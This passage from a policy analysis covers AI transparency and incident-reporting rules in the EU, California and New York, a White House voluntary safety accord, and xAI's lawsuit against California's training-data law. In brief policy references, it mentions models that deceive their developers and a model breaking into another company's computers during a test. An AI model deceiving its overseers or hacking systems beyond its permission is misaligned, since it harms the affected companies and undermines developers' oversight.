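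| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | A roadmap for safety controls | No fixed reports | None |

The disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act began in August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. The Act excuses some open source models from part of the paperwork, but not from the public training summary.

OpenAI's public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens, which is the highest of three size ranges for text in the European Commission's template. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI used 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. Meta had voluntarily given an exact figure for Llama 3.1. OpenAI's summary also describes its sources mostly by category, so a novelist could read all of it and still not know whether her books were included.

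The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit was small for the job, with 36 staff, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Until then, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says more than 30 companies received requests. Some requests were about safety, while others were about copyright and transparency, which the Commission aimed especially at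 companies that had not published training summaries. If that account is right, some companies went a year without publishing the summaries the law required, while nobody could fine them.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the earlier Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help it learn of incidents sooner.

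California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must describe the kind of information they removed.

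SB 53 also covers models that developers use only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law's narrow definition of a critical incident, however, centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and on models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test but injures nobody, that may not count. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public will depend on anonymised annual summaries from the state.

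AB 2013, which took effect on the same day, is simpler and applies to many more companies. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to a court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include whether the data contains copyrighted work or personal information. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were working to comply in the summer of 2026.

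New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Its requirements take effect in January 2027, so there are no company filings yet to judge it by.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems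 from hacking into others. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The original text gave no dates, but the White House announced some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

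Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Each company will hire its own auditor, so the doubts about METR's independence at OpenAI apply here too, and METR at least published the terms of its investigation. The Accord could still help if the auditors gain regular access to internal models, though the public would know that an audit had taken place without necessarily learning what it found.

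### xAI's lawsuit and the objections to mandates

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, days before it took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also relied on the constitutional right to free speech, which limits the government's power to make a company say things.

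On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, saying xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In July, CAIDP expected the appeal court to rule later in the year. That ruling would cover only the refusal to suspend the law, so the case could continue whichever side wins the appeal.

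The worry about trade secrets has some force. Google told the Index researchers that a few separate figures can reveal more in combination than any one of them does alone. A common rule of thumb shows how this could happen:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 3.1, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion training tokens is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total that Meta reported. A rival that knows any two of the parameter count, token count and training compute can therefore estimate the third. A full account of how a developer selected and mixed its data would reveal even more.

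But neither AB 2013 nor the EU's public summary requires that much. The EU's size ranges are so wide that the calculation is nearly useless to a rival, and stating that the data includes personal information doesn't reveal a company's recipe. CAIDP adds that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from other people. That is a fair point about copyrighted books and personal data, though how a company chose and combined publicly available material can be a legitimate secret.

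On free speech, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief that the institute filed in the appeal in July. The institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, argues that governments need considerable freedom to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The argument is strong for facts such as the dates when a company collected its data, but it would be weaker if a state made companies describe their models as dangerous or biased, since a company might reasonably reject those opinions.

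The complaint that mandates produce paperwork without insight is harder to answer, because OpenAI's EU summary partly supports it. A company can complete the whole template and still tell readers little they didn't already know. The EU could improve the template with little effort, for example by splitting the top size range or letting authors ask whether a particular work is in the data.

Better questions will not help if companies answer them inaccurately. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups and researchers say that the most demanding EU duties depend on what companies report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. The AI Office has 36 people to evaluate models from more than 30 companies, so it would have to choose carefully which claims to check.

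### How to tell whether mandates work

Another edition of the Index could provide the first evidence, if it keeps the 2025 questions. Wan and colleagues matched their questions about data to the categories in the EU's template and expect scores to rise as companies publish summaries. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers, so he has some stake in the result.

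Companies might have become more open about data for reasons other than the law. To estimate the law's effect, researchers could compare the data scores with those for computing, which EU law does not require companies to describe to the public. If the score for data properties rose from 15% to 45% while the score for computing rose from 26% to 31%, the law might explain about 25 points of the 30-point rise in the data score.

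That comparison would measure how much companies publish, but not whether it is true. To check accuracy, the AI Office could compare a few randomly chosen public summaries with the companies' internal records and report how many contained serious errors. Incident reporting should be judged by whether officials hear about an incident from the developer before they read about it in the news. For each incident, California and the EU could publish the dates when the company discovered it, when the company told them and when the public found out.
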